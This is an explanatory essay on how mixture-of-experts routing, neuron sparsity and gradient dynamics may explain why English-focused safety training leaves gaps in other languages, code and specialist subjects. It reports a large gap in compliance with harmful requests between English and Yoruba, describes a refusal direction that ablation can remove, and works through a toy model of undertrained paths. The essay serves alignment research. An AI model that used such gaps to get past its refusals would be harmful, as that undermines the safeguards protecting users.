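# Input-dependent computation paths and why safety training generalizes unevenly across languages, code, encodings and specialist subjects

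## What is a computation path, and what does safety training change?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first learns from a huge body of text. Developers then give it safety training, using mostly English conversation, to teach it to decline harmful requests. The effect carries over unevenly to other inputs. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful requests in English and 82.9% of the same requests in Yoruba, a West African language.

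A model uses its parts differently on different inputs, which may be one reason safety training generalizes unevenly. The parts that handle an English question may differ from those that handle a Yoruba question, program code or a medical case. An input's computation path is the set of internal parts that causally contribute to processing it. If safety training mostly changed the parts used in English conversation, other inputs could depend on parts that it barely changed. There are other possible causes, such as the model understanding Yoruba poorly, and distinguishing between them requires some knowledge of how the networks work and how researchers measure refusal.

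### How a token passes through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes that list through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point along the way are the token's activations, or hidden state. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token separately. In notation close to that of *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025), with $h_t^l$ for the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$:

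$$x_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attention}(h_1^{l-1},\dots,h_t^{l-1}), \qquad h_t^l = x_t^l + \text{FFN}(x_t^l)$$

Both blocks add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

A feed-forward block has thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the incoming hidden state, multiplies its fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the block's output. A neuron with an activation near zero adds almost nothing for that token. We can therefore ask how much each neuron contributed to the block's output for a given input.

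### Experts and routers

In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward weights. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward block into several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A small component called the router chooses which ones. This design now dominates. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) noted that the ten top-ranked models with a known architecture all used it. The largest model in the *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion (about 3%) are active for any one token.

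The standard router is very simple. As Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set it out, it multiplies the hidden state $x_t$ by a matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the $k$ highest scores, and turns those into weights that sum to one:

$$s_t = W x_t + b, \qquad S_t = \text{TopK}(s_t, k)$$

$$g_{ti} = \frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{\sum_{j \in S_t} e^{s_{tj}}}, \qquad y_t = \sum_{i \in S_t} g_{ti}\, E_i(x_t)$$

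Here $E_i(x_t)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $y_t$ is the output of the layer. Experts outside $S_t$ do not run.

Suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and a token gets the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 2 run. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, their weights are 7.39/10.11 ≈ 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 ≈ 0.27. Now suppose the same word appears in another context, and a modest shift in the hidden state raises expert 3's score from 0.5 to 1.2 while the other scores stay the same. Expert 3 replaces expert 2, whose weight drops from 0.27 to zero, and experts 1 and 3 run with weights of about 0.69 and 0.31.

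Some models convert all the scores to probabilities before selecting experts. In the first case, this would select the same two experts but give them weights of 0.61 and 0.22.

Yoon and colleagues worked with four open models, which give an idea of the usual proportions:

| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Layers | Experts run per token in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B / 3.3B | 48 | 8 of 128 |
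| GPT-OSS-20B | 21B / 3.6B | 24 | 4 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B / 2.4B | 27 | 6 of 64, plus 2 that always run |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7B / 1.3B | 16 | 8 of 64 |

Each layer selects experts separately, so a token follows a path through the whole model. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, call the sequence of top-scoring experts an expert path. With 24 layers of 16 experts, there are about 10^29 possible paths, far more than the roughly 10^13 tokens in a large training run. In practice, tokens concentrate in a tiny fraction of these paths. Gu and colleagues found that some paths mostly carried punctuation, while others carried people's names or verbs of speech.

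We also seem to learn more from the path than from any single expert. Ye and colleagues found that individual experts respond to unrelated concepts, whereas tokens that share a path across several layers tend to share a meaning. They followed the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that it took three different groups of paths, depending on whether it marked a type in Python code, introduced a phrase or separated hours from minutes. An expert path is only part of a computation path in the wider sense, which also includes neurons, features and attention heads (the separate units of an attention block).

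### Dense models

A dense model has no router, but its computation also depends on the input because different neurons respond to different inputs. The activation function affects how sharply neurons divide into active and inactive. Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model, uses a function that returns exactly zero for any negative input. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of the model's feed-forward activations are zero on average, so most of its feed-forward neurons contribute nothing when it processes a typical token.

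Most modern models use smoother activation functions that rarely give an exact zero. To find out how many activations such models need, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, set the smallest ones to zero and raised the share until accuracy fell by 1%. The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models they tested could do without a substantial share. Larger models generally tolerated more, and the tolerable share varied a good deal from task to task. So dense models also have input-dependent paths, but without sharp boundaries. Researchers can list which parts of a mixture-of-experts model ran, but in a dense model they have to choose a threshold, and the size of the path depends on that choice.

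### Directions, features and circuits

Individual neurons are hard to study because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of studying neurons one at a time. A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction as an arrow in that space. How far the point lies along the arrow measures how strongly some property is present. A feature is a direction that stands for a recognizable concept, such as a programming language or a kind of danger.

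There are two common ways to find one. When the researcher already knows which contrast matters, an average will do. Wang and colleagues computed the mean activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones and subtracted the second from the first:

$$r = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmless})$$

The result is the refusal direction, which influences whether a model refuses.

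Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder when they do not know in advance what to look for. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of candidate features, with a penalty that keeps all but a few of them at zero for any given token. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this list an overcomplete dictionary because it has more entries than the activations have dimensions. The entries often look meaningful, but they are not a definitive inventory of what the model represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a sparse autoencoder may split one concept into several features or merge related concepts into one.

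A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a circuit for refusal in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a 30-million-feature relative of the sparse autoencoder. They asked the model for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model writes an advertisement for either product alone but refuses to write one for the combination. More generally, they found that features for particular dangers feed features for harmful requests in general, which feed features that produce the refusal. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

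### What safety training changes

Safety training adjusts a model's weights after pretraining, the initial stage of learning from general text. It comes in three main forms, which developers usually combine.

**Training on examples** teaches the model to imitate good answers. For safety, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) minimizes $\alpha$ times the error on harmful requests paired with refusals, plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the error on harmless requests paired with helpful answers. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on safety and may make the model less useful.

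**Preferences.** The training data contain two answers to the same request, one better than the other. In the older method a separate model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and its predictions then serve as rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips that step. The formula in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) depends on how much probability an answer $y$ to request $x$ has gained, which can be written as

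$$G(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

with $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen earlier copy. If $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one, training raises

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[G(y^+) - G(y^-)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. In words, the better answer has to gain probability relative to the worse one, with the earlier copy as the baseline.

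In reward-based training, the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version. The scores may come from learned human preferences, automatic checks or, as *RISA* (2026) recounts in its history of the field, written principles.

More training stages do not always make a model safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo 3, a model whose intermediate versions are public, on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. Training on examples reduced that to 3.0% in the ordinary chat version. Preference training raised it again, and it was 3.9% after reward training. Most of the drop came early, but the stages also differed in their data and goals, so we can't use these figures to rank the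 three methods.

How safety training changes the network internally is much less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features when they built their dictionary from pretraining text alone, while features for specific dangers responded mostly to pretraining text. They suggest that the model learns concepts of harm in pretraining and that later training connects them to refusal. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They ranked neurons by the size of their contribution at successive points in the training of three model families. The median rank correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.842–0.939 during pretraining and 0.997–0.998 afterwards, so the same neurons apparently stay important through later training. But the study did not separate safety training from other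 post-training, and a small change to a few connections could alter refusals without disturbing the ranking.

### How researchers score refusal

The basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. There are usually too many answers to read by hand, so an automated judge usually sorts them. Wang and colleagues translated non-English requests and answers into English, then used WildGuard, a classifier that labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. Translation and judging can both introduce errors, which could easily obscure a gap of two or three points between languages, but hardly one of 81 points. A muddled answer that helps nobody can also count as compliance. Papers that test whether the answer is in fact harmful call their measure attack success rate, which is not interchangeable with the compliance rate.

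Wang and colleagues also used a faster measure that needs no full answer. Their refusal score looks at the first token of the reply and compares the total probability of typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry", with that of everything else:

$$\text{refusal score} = \log P(\text{refusal openings}) - \log P(\text{all other tokens})$$

The score is about 2.2 when refusal openings have a combined probability of 90%, and about −2.2 when they have 10%. The openings differ by language, so each language needs its own list of openings.

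A model that refused every request would have a perfect compliance rate but would be useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look sensitive. *RISA* cites earlier work in which a small amount of safety data made models safer, but too much made them refuse safe prompts.

### Correlational and causal evidence

Much of the research on computation paths provides correlational evidence, showing that some part of a model is active when the model does something. Causal evidence requires an intervention, most commonly ablation, which means switching a part off to see whether the behaviour changes. A researcher can set a neuron's activation to zero, disable an expert, or subtract the component of the activations along a given direction.

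*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show what each kind of evidence can establish. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be read from that layer, but an earlier layer may be causing both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the layer affects refusal under the conditions of the test. There may still be other refusal mechanisms, and the result may not hold for new kinds of prompts.

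Yoon and colleagues tested how much the choice of experts matters, using correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the eight experts chosen in the final layer with each of 32 other sets of eight. For 78.7% of tokens the replacement hardly mattered, since the alternatives still gave the right continuation an average probability above 90%. On the hardest 6.9%, the best alternative raised that probability from 40.2% to 60.6%. So two inputs can use different experts with little effect on what the model writes, at least when the difference is confined to one layer. Knowing which experts are active in English and in Yoruba is therefore not enough to explain why the model refuses in one language and not in the other.

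The question is therefore whether safety training, given mostly through English conversation, reaches the parts of a model that process other languages, program code, encoded text and specialist subjects. Paths do differ to some extent. For instance, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* that routing in the early and late layers depends on the input language. Safe behaviour differs as well, as the Yoruba figures show. It is still unsettled whether the difference in paths causes the difference in behaviour, or whether the model has one refusal mechanism for all inputs and some of them fail to trigger it.

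## Do different languages and subjects use different parts of a model?

Researchers can compare which experts a mixture-of-experts model's router favours for different inputs. Bandarkar and colleagues did this for four open models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, OLMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model that runs 2 of 16 experts in each of its 32 layers. They used passages from FLORES-200, a collection translated into many languages, in English and 12 other languages, from French and Chinese to Bambara, a West African language. The passages have the same content in every language, so differences in routing should come mostly from the language itself.

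### Measuring the difference in routing

A passage and its translation do not line up token by token, so Bandarkar and colleagues compared averages. At each layer, they averaged the router's probabilities for the $E$ experts over a passage, which gives a list $q$ of the weight that each expert receives. They then compared the English list with the list for the translation, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical lists and grows as they differ. One way to write it uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a list spreads its weight:

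$$H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

$$D_{JS}(q_1, q_2) = H\!\left(\frac{q_1+q_2}{2}\right) - \frac{H(q_1)+H(q_2)}{2}$$

Entropy reaches its maximum, $\log E$, when all experts get equal weight. It falls with depth in these models because the routers become more selective, and selective routers can produce larger divergences. To compare layers fairly, the researchers divided by an upper limit on the divergence, given the two entropies:

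$$D = \frac{D_{JS}(q_1,q_2)}{\log E - \frac{1}{2}\left[H(q_1)+H(q_2)\right]}$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, with average weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for English and 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 for another language. The raw divergence is 0.25 and the normalized divergence is 0.57. In a less selective layer, the weights might be 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for English and 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 for the other language. The raw divergence falls to 0.03, but the normalized divergence is 0.63. In both layers, the first expert gets the most weight for English and the second gets the most for the other language, but only the normalized measure gives the two layers similar values.

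### Languages differ most in the first and last layers

Routing generally followed a U-shape, differing most from English in the first and last layers and least in the middle. Qwen3 showed this pattern most clearly, and the other models had exceptions. In OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, most languages did not show the U-shape, though French and Chinese did. GPT-OSS diverged more in its first layers than in its last. Phi-3.5-MoE sent every language to the same few experts in its first layer, which the researchers could not explain.

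The languages a model understood best also had the most English-like routing in its middle layers. Bandarkar and colleagues measured understanding with Belebele, a reading test based on the same passages. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between routing divergence from English and test accuracy was between −0.95 and −0.80. In GPT-OSS it was about −0.4 to −0.6, and the other two models fell in between. With only 12 languages, a correlation of −0.5 would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the GPT-OSS result is weak on its own. The models scored close to guessing in Bambara, and their routing for it stayed far from their English routing at every depth.

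Non-English text also seems to rely on fewer experts. Two random tokens from the same passage generally shared more experts if the passage was not in English, and many more in the last layers. This is probably because these models have many experts for writing English and few for writing everything else.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, compared how often each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B ran for many pairs of languages, including pairs without English. Routing was most similar between languages from the same family or with similar scripts, such as Russian and Ukrainian, or Chinese and Japanese. Chinese and Japanese belong to different families but share many characters, so script apparently matters as well as ancestry. Chen and colleagues also followed the pairs among English, Chinese and Arabic through the layers, and routing was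 again most similar in the middle.

In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) studied how training changes these patterns. OLMoE originally sent all non-English languages through much the same experts, and English through others. They trained it further on 35 billion tokens, split evenly across seven languages. Each non-English language then spread over more experts, and clear separation between languages grew mainly in the final layers, though the researchers had expected the experts to divide up by language. English remained separate from the other languages.

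They also tested what predicts similar routing in the last layer. Vocabulary overlap, the share of tokens two languages have in common, had a rank correlation of −0.56 with routing divergence, while language family had a correlation of only 0.11. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and had very similar routing, whereas English and Dutch, though closely related, share only about 9% and had quite different routing.

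Khandelwal and colleagues found the lowest divergence in the first layer, which seems to contradict the U-shape. However, they used the raw measure, which gives low values wherever routers are unselective, as in the worked example above. Bandarkar and colleagues also found the fewest U-shapes in OLMoE. I would not read much into the conflict until someone runs both measures on the same data.

### Testing whether the experts matter

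So far this is correlational evidence. Chen and colleagues went further by switching experts off. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of its use, after adjusting for the amount of text. They then blocked the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers, and gave the model mathematics problems in that language. They scored both the answers and how consistently the model wrote in the language of the question:

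| Layers with exclusive experts off | Swahili accuracy | Bengali accuracy | French accuracy | French consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 84.8% | 86.4% | 88.0 |
| Early | 6.8% | 53.6% | 87.2% | 89.6 |
| Middle | 48.0% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 88.4 |
| Late | 20.4% | 72.4% | 88.0% | 3.6 |

Switching off the early experts made the model keep misreading the problems in Swahili and Bengali, while switching off the late ones made it mix languages. On the French problems, the model almost stopped writing consistently in French but solved slightly more of them, so it could evidently do the mathematics without the experts it needed to write French. Switching off the experts exclusive to other languages made little difference.

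The middle layers look much less language-specific, but the test was weaker there because they contain fewer exclusive experts, so Chen and colleagues removed less of the network. The number of exclusive experts also varied with how much training text a language has. English and Chinese, the two main training languages, had the most. French, German and other well-resourced languages had very few and did well mostly with shared experts. Swahili and Bengali had more exclusive experts than these well-resourced languages but performed worse. Both are low-resource languages, meaning that little text or few tools are available for training models in them.

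If weaker languages fail to reach the shared experts, then pushing them towards those experts should help. Bandarkar and colleagues tried this in three of their four models. They first found the experts that English mathematics or medical text used much more often than general English text. When the model later answered questions in other languages, they raised the router's scores for those experts, but only in the middle layers. In some runs they added half a standard deviation to the score, and in others they practically forced the router to choose the expert. The averages for non-English languages were:

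| Model | Mathematics, before and after | Medicine, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

All six averages rose by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points after the researchers changed 2 to 23 experts. Results for single languages were noisier. GPT-OSS gained 9.6 points in Swahili mathematics, while Qwen3 lost 4.4 in Thai. The researchers tuned the settings for each model, which may have inflated the gains, but the choice of layers clearly mattered, because scores fell when the changes went slightly outside the middle layers.

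Chen and colleagues got a similar gain in Qwen3 with a different steering method and another mathematics test. Steering towards experts associated with English raised the average score across six languages by 1.9 points. The score rose by 7.2 points in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, and did not improve in Japanese.

I think this is good evidence that middle-layer routing affects performance, but the effect is small compared with the gap between languages. After Bandarkar and colleagues steered the routing, Qwen3 still solved only 51.6% of the Swahili problems, compared with about 95% in English. Either most of the gap has other causes, or steering a few experts fixes only a small part of the routing problem.

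### Subjects differ less, and in other layers

Subjects showed the opposite pattern. Bandarkar and colleagues compared English mathematics problems and medical instructions with the general English passages and found the largest routing differences in the middle layers. These differences were smaller than those between languages.

They also looked for individual specialists. For each expert, they subtracted the share of general tokens on which it ran from the share of specialist tokens on which it ran. An expert that ran on 45% of medical tokens and 10% of general ones would score 0.35. At a cutoff of 0.3, none of the four models had a single expert that specialized both in a non-English language and in mathematics or medicine, though weaker preferences could still overlap. The results of switching experts off were consistent with this separation. The models still performed fairly well with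 many language experts switched off in the middle layers, or with subject experts switched off in the early and late layers. They did much worse with language experts switched off in the early and late layers, or with subject experts switched off in the middle layers.

Older work found hardly any specialization by subject. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) studied Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that runs 2 of 8 experts in each layer. They counted how often each expert ran in the first, middle and last layers on several kinds of text. The model used its experts in very similar proportions for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of machine-generated mathematics problems differed slightly, mostly in the first and last layers.

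The choice of expert seemed to depend more on a token's form than on its topic. The word "self" in Python code and the word "Question" in English often went through the same expert, and indentation in code always went to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also often shared an expert. In the middle layer, they had the same top expert 24–28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

Two differences between the studies may explain their conflicting results. The model Jiang and colleagues studied has eight experts per layer, which may be too few for narrow specialists, while Qwen3 has 128. Jiang and colleagues also mostly compared one kind of prose with another, whereas Bandarkar and colleagues compared problems and instructions with prose. Some of the apparent effect of mathematics or medicine may therefore come from format.

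A third possibility is that experts specialize in odd collections of narrow topics. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this in GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then grouped those features by meaning. The features of an expert with one coherent subject would all fall into one group, while random features would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 in GPT-OSS and 10.8 in OLMoE, so an expert's topics are somewhat related but very mixed.

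They suggest two reasons. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, developers usually train routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts, so if a small training batch contains few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among many experts.

These averages come from layer 20 of 24 in GPT-OSS and the last layer of OLMoE, not from the middle layers, where Bandarkar and colleagues found the largest subject differences. An expert can also process a dozen unrelated topics and still run more often on medical text than on other text. And even if no expert specializes in medicine, medical and everyday questions could take different paths through several layers, as the colons that Ye and colleagues followed did. Still, the evidence is weaker for separate subject paths than for separate language paths.

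### Features and neurons

Researchers can study the same question without relying on experts. Anthropic asked whether separate French and Chinese versions of Claude run in parallel or all languages share some core. The team that traced the refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how the model produces the opposite of "small" when asked in English, French and Chinese.

For all three prompts, features for the idea of an opposite acted on features for smallness to produce features for largeness. Other features tracked the language and helped turn the result into the right word. Of the 27 features the team placed in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuit diagrams. Even on this simple task, the paths overlapped a good deal but were not the same.

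The team then suppressed the "opposite" features in each prompt and inserted "synonym" features from an English prompt. The model now gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. However, the synonym swap needed about six times the features' natural strength, so it shows that the features can work across languages, but not that they normally have such a large effect.

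A broader test used paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. For each layer, the team measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph divided by the number active in either. Overlap was low at the beginning and end of the model and higher in the middle, where it also exceeded the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. English still had some advantage because the shared features often had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

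In a medical example from the same project, the prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests. The model activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never mentioned the condition. These features led it to ask about visual disturbances. When the team suppressed them, it asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. A model's response to a specialist question can therefore depend on features that ordinary conversation would rarely activate, even if much of the computation path is shared with other text.

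Work on individual neurons also finds more separation at the ends. Khandelwal and colleagues cite earlier research on dense models that found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last few layers. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, describe a common way to find them. For each neuron, it takes the probability $p_z$ that the neuron is active on text in language $z$, rescales these probabilities so that they sum to one, and computes their entropy:

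$$p'_z = \frac{p_z}{\sum_y p_y}, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_z p'_z \log p'_z$$

Low entropy means the neuron responds mostly to one or two languages. If a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 3% of English and Spanish ones, the entropy is about 0.37. Equal activity in all three languages would give 1.10. The researcher keeps the neurons with the lowest entropy, as long as they are active often enough in at least one language. The researcher then has to run an ablation test to check whether these neurons matter more for their own language than for others.

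### Code and ordinary text

Kargaran and colleagues applied the method to 11 programming languages and English in two dense models, Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B. In Llama 3.1, switching off the neurons selected for a language usually harmed the prediction of that language most. The method did not work well for C# and Java, which have much in common with other programming languages. In CodeLlama, only English had clearly separate neurons.

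The selected neurons were mostly in the first five of the models' 32 layers, with a smaller cluster around layers 18–22. Those exclusive to one programming language were mainly in the last three layers. The researchers could switch off English-specific neurons with little loss on code, but it is hard to find English neurons that are not also needed for other human languages. This matters for safety training based on English conversation, because some of the neurons that support English text apparently do little for code.

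Other parts clearly serve both. In a second experiment, Kargaran and colleagues had the models translate programs from one programming language to another, and read out the most likely next tokens from each intermediate layer as if it were the last. English words and keywords from several programming languages appeared among these tokens before the correct output token became the most likely. The models therefore seem to work partly with representations that aren't specific to one programming language.

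The depth of the shared part differs between models. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) looked for neurons that respond to particular constructs, such as loops, in Python and Rust. Both code models he tested shared neurons between the two languages for nearly all of the seven matched constructs. For both languages, the clearest signals were around layers 17–19 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but around layers 6–7 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so researchers can't assume that something found in one model will be at the same layer in another.

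Arithmetic provides the best causal test of whether a model uses the same parts for code and text. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama models on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. The format strongly affected accuracy. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, got 21% of multiplications right in symbols, 48% in word problems and 73% in Python.

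The results mostly suggest that the formats share arithmetic neurons rather than each having a separate circuit. Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the answer in each format, and found that the most important ones overlapped across all three. In the second half of Llama-3-8B, they then left the shared neurons alone and fixed all the remaining neurons at their average activations. For addition and subtraction, roughly 100–500 shared neurons per layer were enough to keep performance close to normal. Fixing the shared neurons instead quickly ruined performance, while fixing an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

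They also took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80–85% of multiplication errors. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. So the model had a circuit that could handle the format in which it failed, but the input had not activated it correctly.

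However, the copied activations may already contain the answer. In Llama-3-8B, a simple classifier could read the answer from the hidden state by layer 19, and the copied neurons came from layer 16 onwards. The transfer therefore shows that all three formats produce their answers through common neurons, but not that they share every earlier step. Naganna and colleagues cite other work in which the attention pathway that carries numbers to the end of a plain sum was not enough for word problems or code. Their own experiments did not alter attention or the early layers, and covered only simple sums in models without instruction training.

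### How separate are the paths?

Different languages and subjects use partly different parts of a model, and the amount of overlap depends on depth. A request in French probably shares most of its middle-layer processing with the same request in English, while its first and last stages rely more on parts specific to French. Somewhere between those stages, the meaning of a text should affect the hidden state more than its language does. Input in Bambara, and to a lesser extent Swahili, may never fully reach the shared part. Code has some neurons of its own, especially near the output, but also uses parts that process ordinary text. Specialist subjects probably differ more in which features are active than in which experts run in a mixture-of-experts model.

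All of these experiments measured capability in reading comprehension, mathematics, medical questions or text prediction. None compared responses to harmful requests across languages or subjects, or tested for experts linked to refusal. They show that partly separate paths exist, but safety training may still have reached those paths, or may act mainly on the parts they share.

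## Why might safety training reach some paths and miss others?

During training, the loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired answer, and a weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes. After each batch of examples, an optimizer uses the gradients to move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight whose gradient is zero gets no correction. Safety training on harmful requests in English could therefore miss a path if those requests produce zero gradient for the path's weights.

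### Which parts receive a gradient

The output of a mixture-of-experts layer is a weighted sum over the selected experts. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of expert $i$ and $L$ for the loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_{t\,:\,i \in S_t} g_{ti} \left(\frac{\partial E_i(x_t)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}$$

The sum includes only tokens for which the router selected expert $i$. If the router never selects an expert during an example, that expert gets exactly zero gradient from that example. Developers often compute the loss only on the reply, but the gradient flows back through the attention layers to the request's tokens, so the experts that process the request also get some gradient.

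Few experts in a real model would go unused for a whole example. If Qwen3-30B-A3B selected 8 of its 128 experts evenly and independently for each token, the chance of an expert going unused in a 100-token example would be $(15/16)^{100}$, or about 0.2%. Real routing is more concentrated, but how often an expert runs on the tokens that affect refusal probably matters more than whether it runs at all.

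Other parts are common to all inputs. Attention weights get some gradient from every example, as do the experts that always run in models such as DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The residual stream has no weights, but gradients pass through it, and a change in what one part adds to it can affect every later part. The embedding table, which turns each token into its first list of numbers, is only partly shared. On the input side, an English example updates only the entries for the tokens it contains, and many Yoruba tokens never appear in English text.

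Dense models have a milder version of the same problem. The gradient on a neuron's output vector is proportional to the neuron's activation, so a token that doesn't activate the neuron contributes nothing to that gradient. With smooth activation functions, most neurons receive at least a small update from each token.

### The gradient fades once refusal is likely

Suppose the model refuses a request with probability $p$, and training minimizes $-\log p$. It is convenient to work with the log-odds of refusal, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the gradient is then very simple:

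$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

The gradient has size 0.90 at a refusal probability of 10% and 0.01 at 99%. Direct preference optimization has a similar factor, which shrinks as the better answer's margin over the worse one grows. Once a model refuses most of its training requests, training on more requests of the same kind changes it very little.

Reward-based training has another problem, because the model learns only from answers it happens to write. If a refusal earns 1 and compliance earns 0, the gradient of the average reward with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time but only about 0.01 when it refuses 1% of the time, so a path on which the model almost never refuses will improve very slowly. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the model's starting point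 strongly affects what reward training can do.

### A toy example with two experts

In this invented example, a model has two experts, A and B, which share no parameters, and it sends each harmful request entirely to one of them. Both paths initially refuse 10% of harmful requests. A developer trains the model once on each of 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 980 go to A and 20 to B. Each prompt raises the log-odds of refusal on its own path by $0.05(1-p)$, where $p$ is that path's current probability of refusal.

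| | Path through A | Path through B | All training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Refusal rate before training | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal rate after training | 98% | 21% | 96% |
| Average loss before training | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Average loss after training | 0.02 | 1.58 | 0.05 |

The average loss has fallen by about 98%. If the developer tests the model on new prompts that split between the experts in the same way, it will comply with only 4% of them. But if 90% of harmful requests in another language go to B, the model will comply with 72% of those requests.

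B can still learn. At the end of training, one more prompt through B would raise its log-odds about 35 times as much as one more prompt through A would raise A's. After 14 passes through the same data, the model would refuse about 90% of harmful requests that take B, but a developer who watches the average has little reason to continue that long. Dividing the original 1,000 prompts evenly between the paths would have raised the refusal rate to about 95% on both after a single pass.

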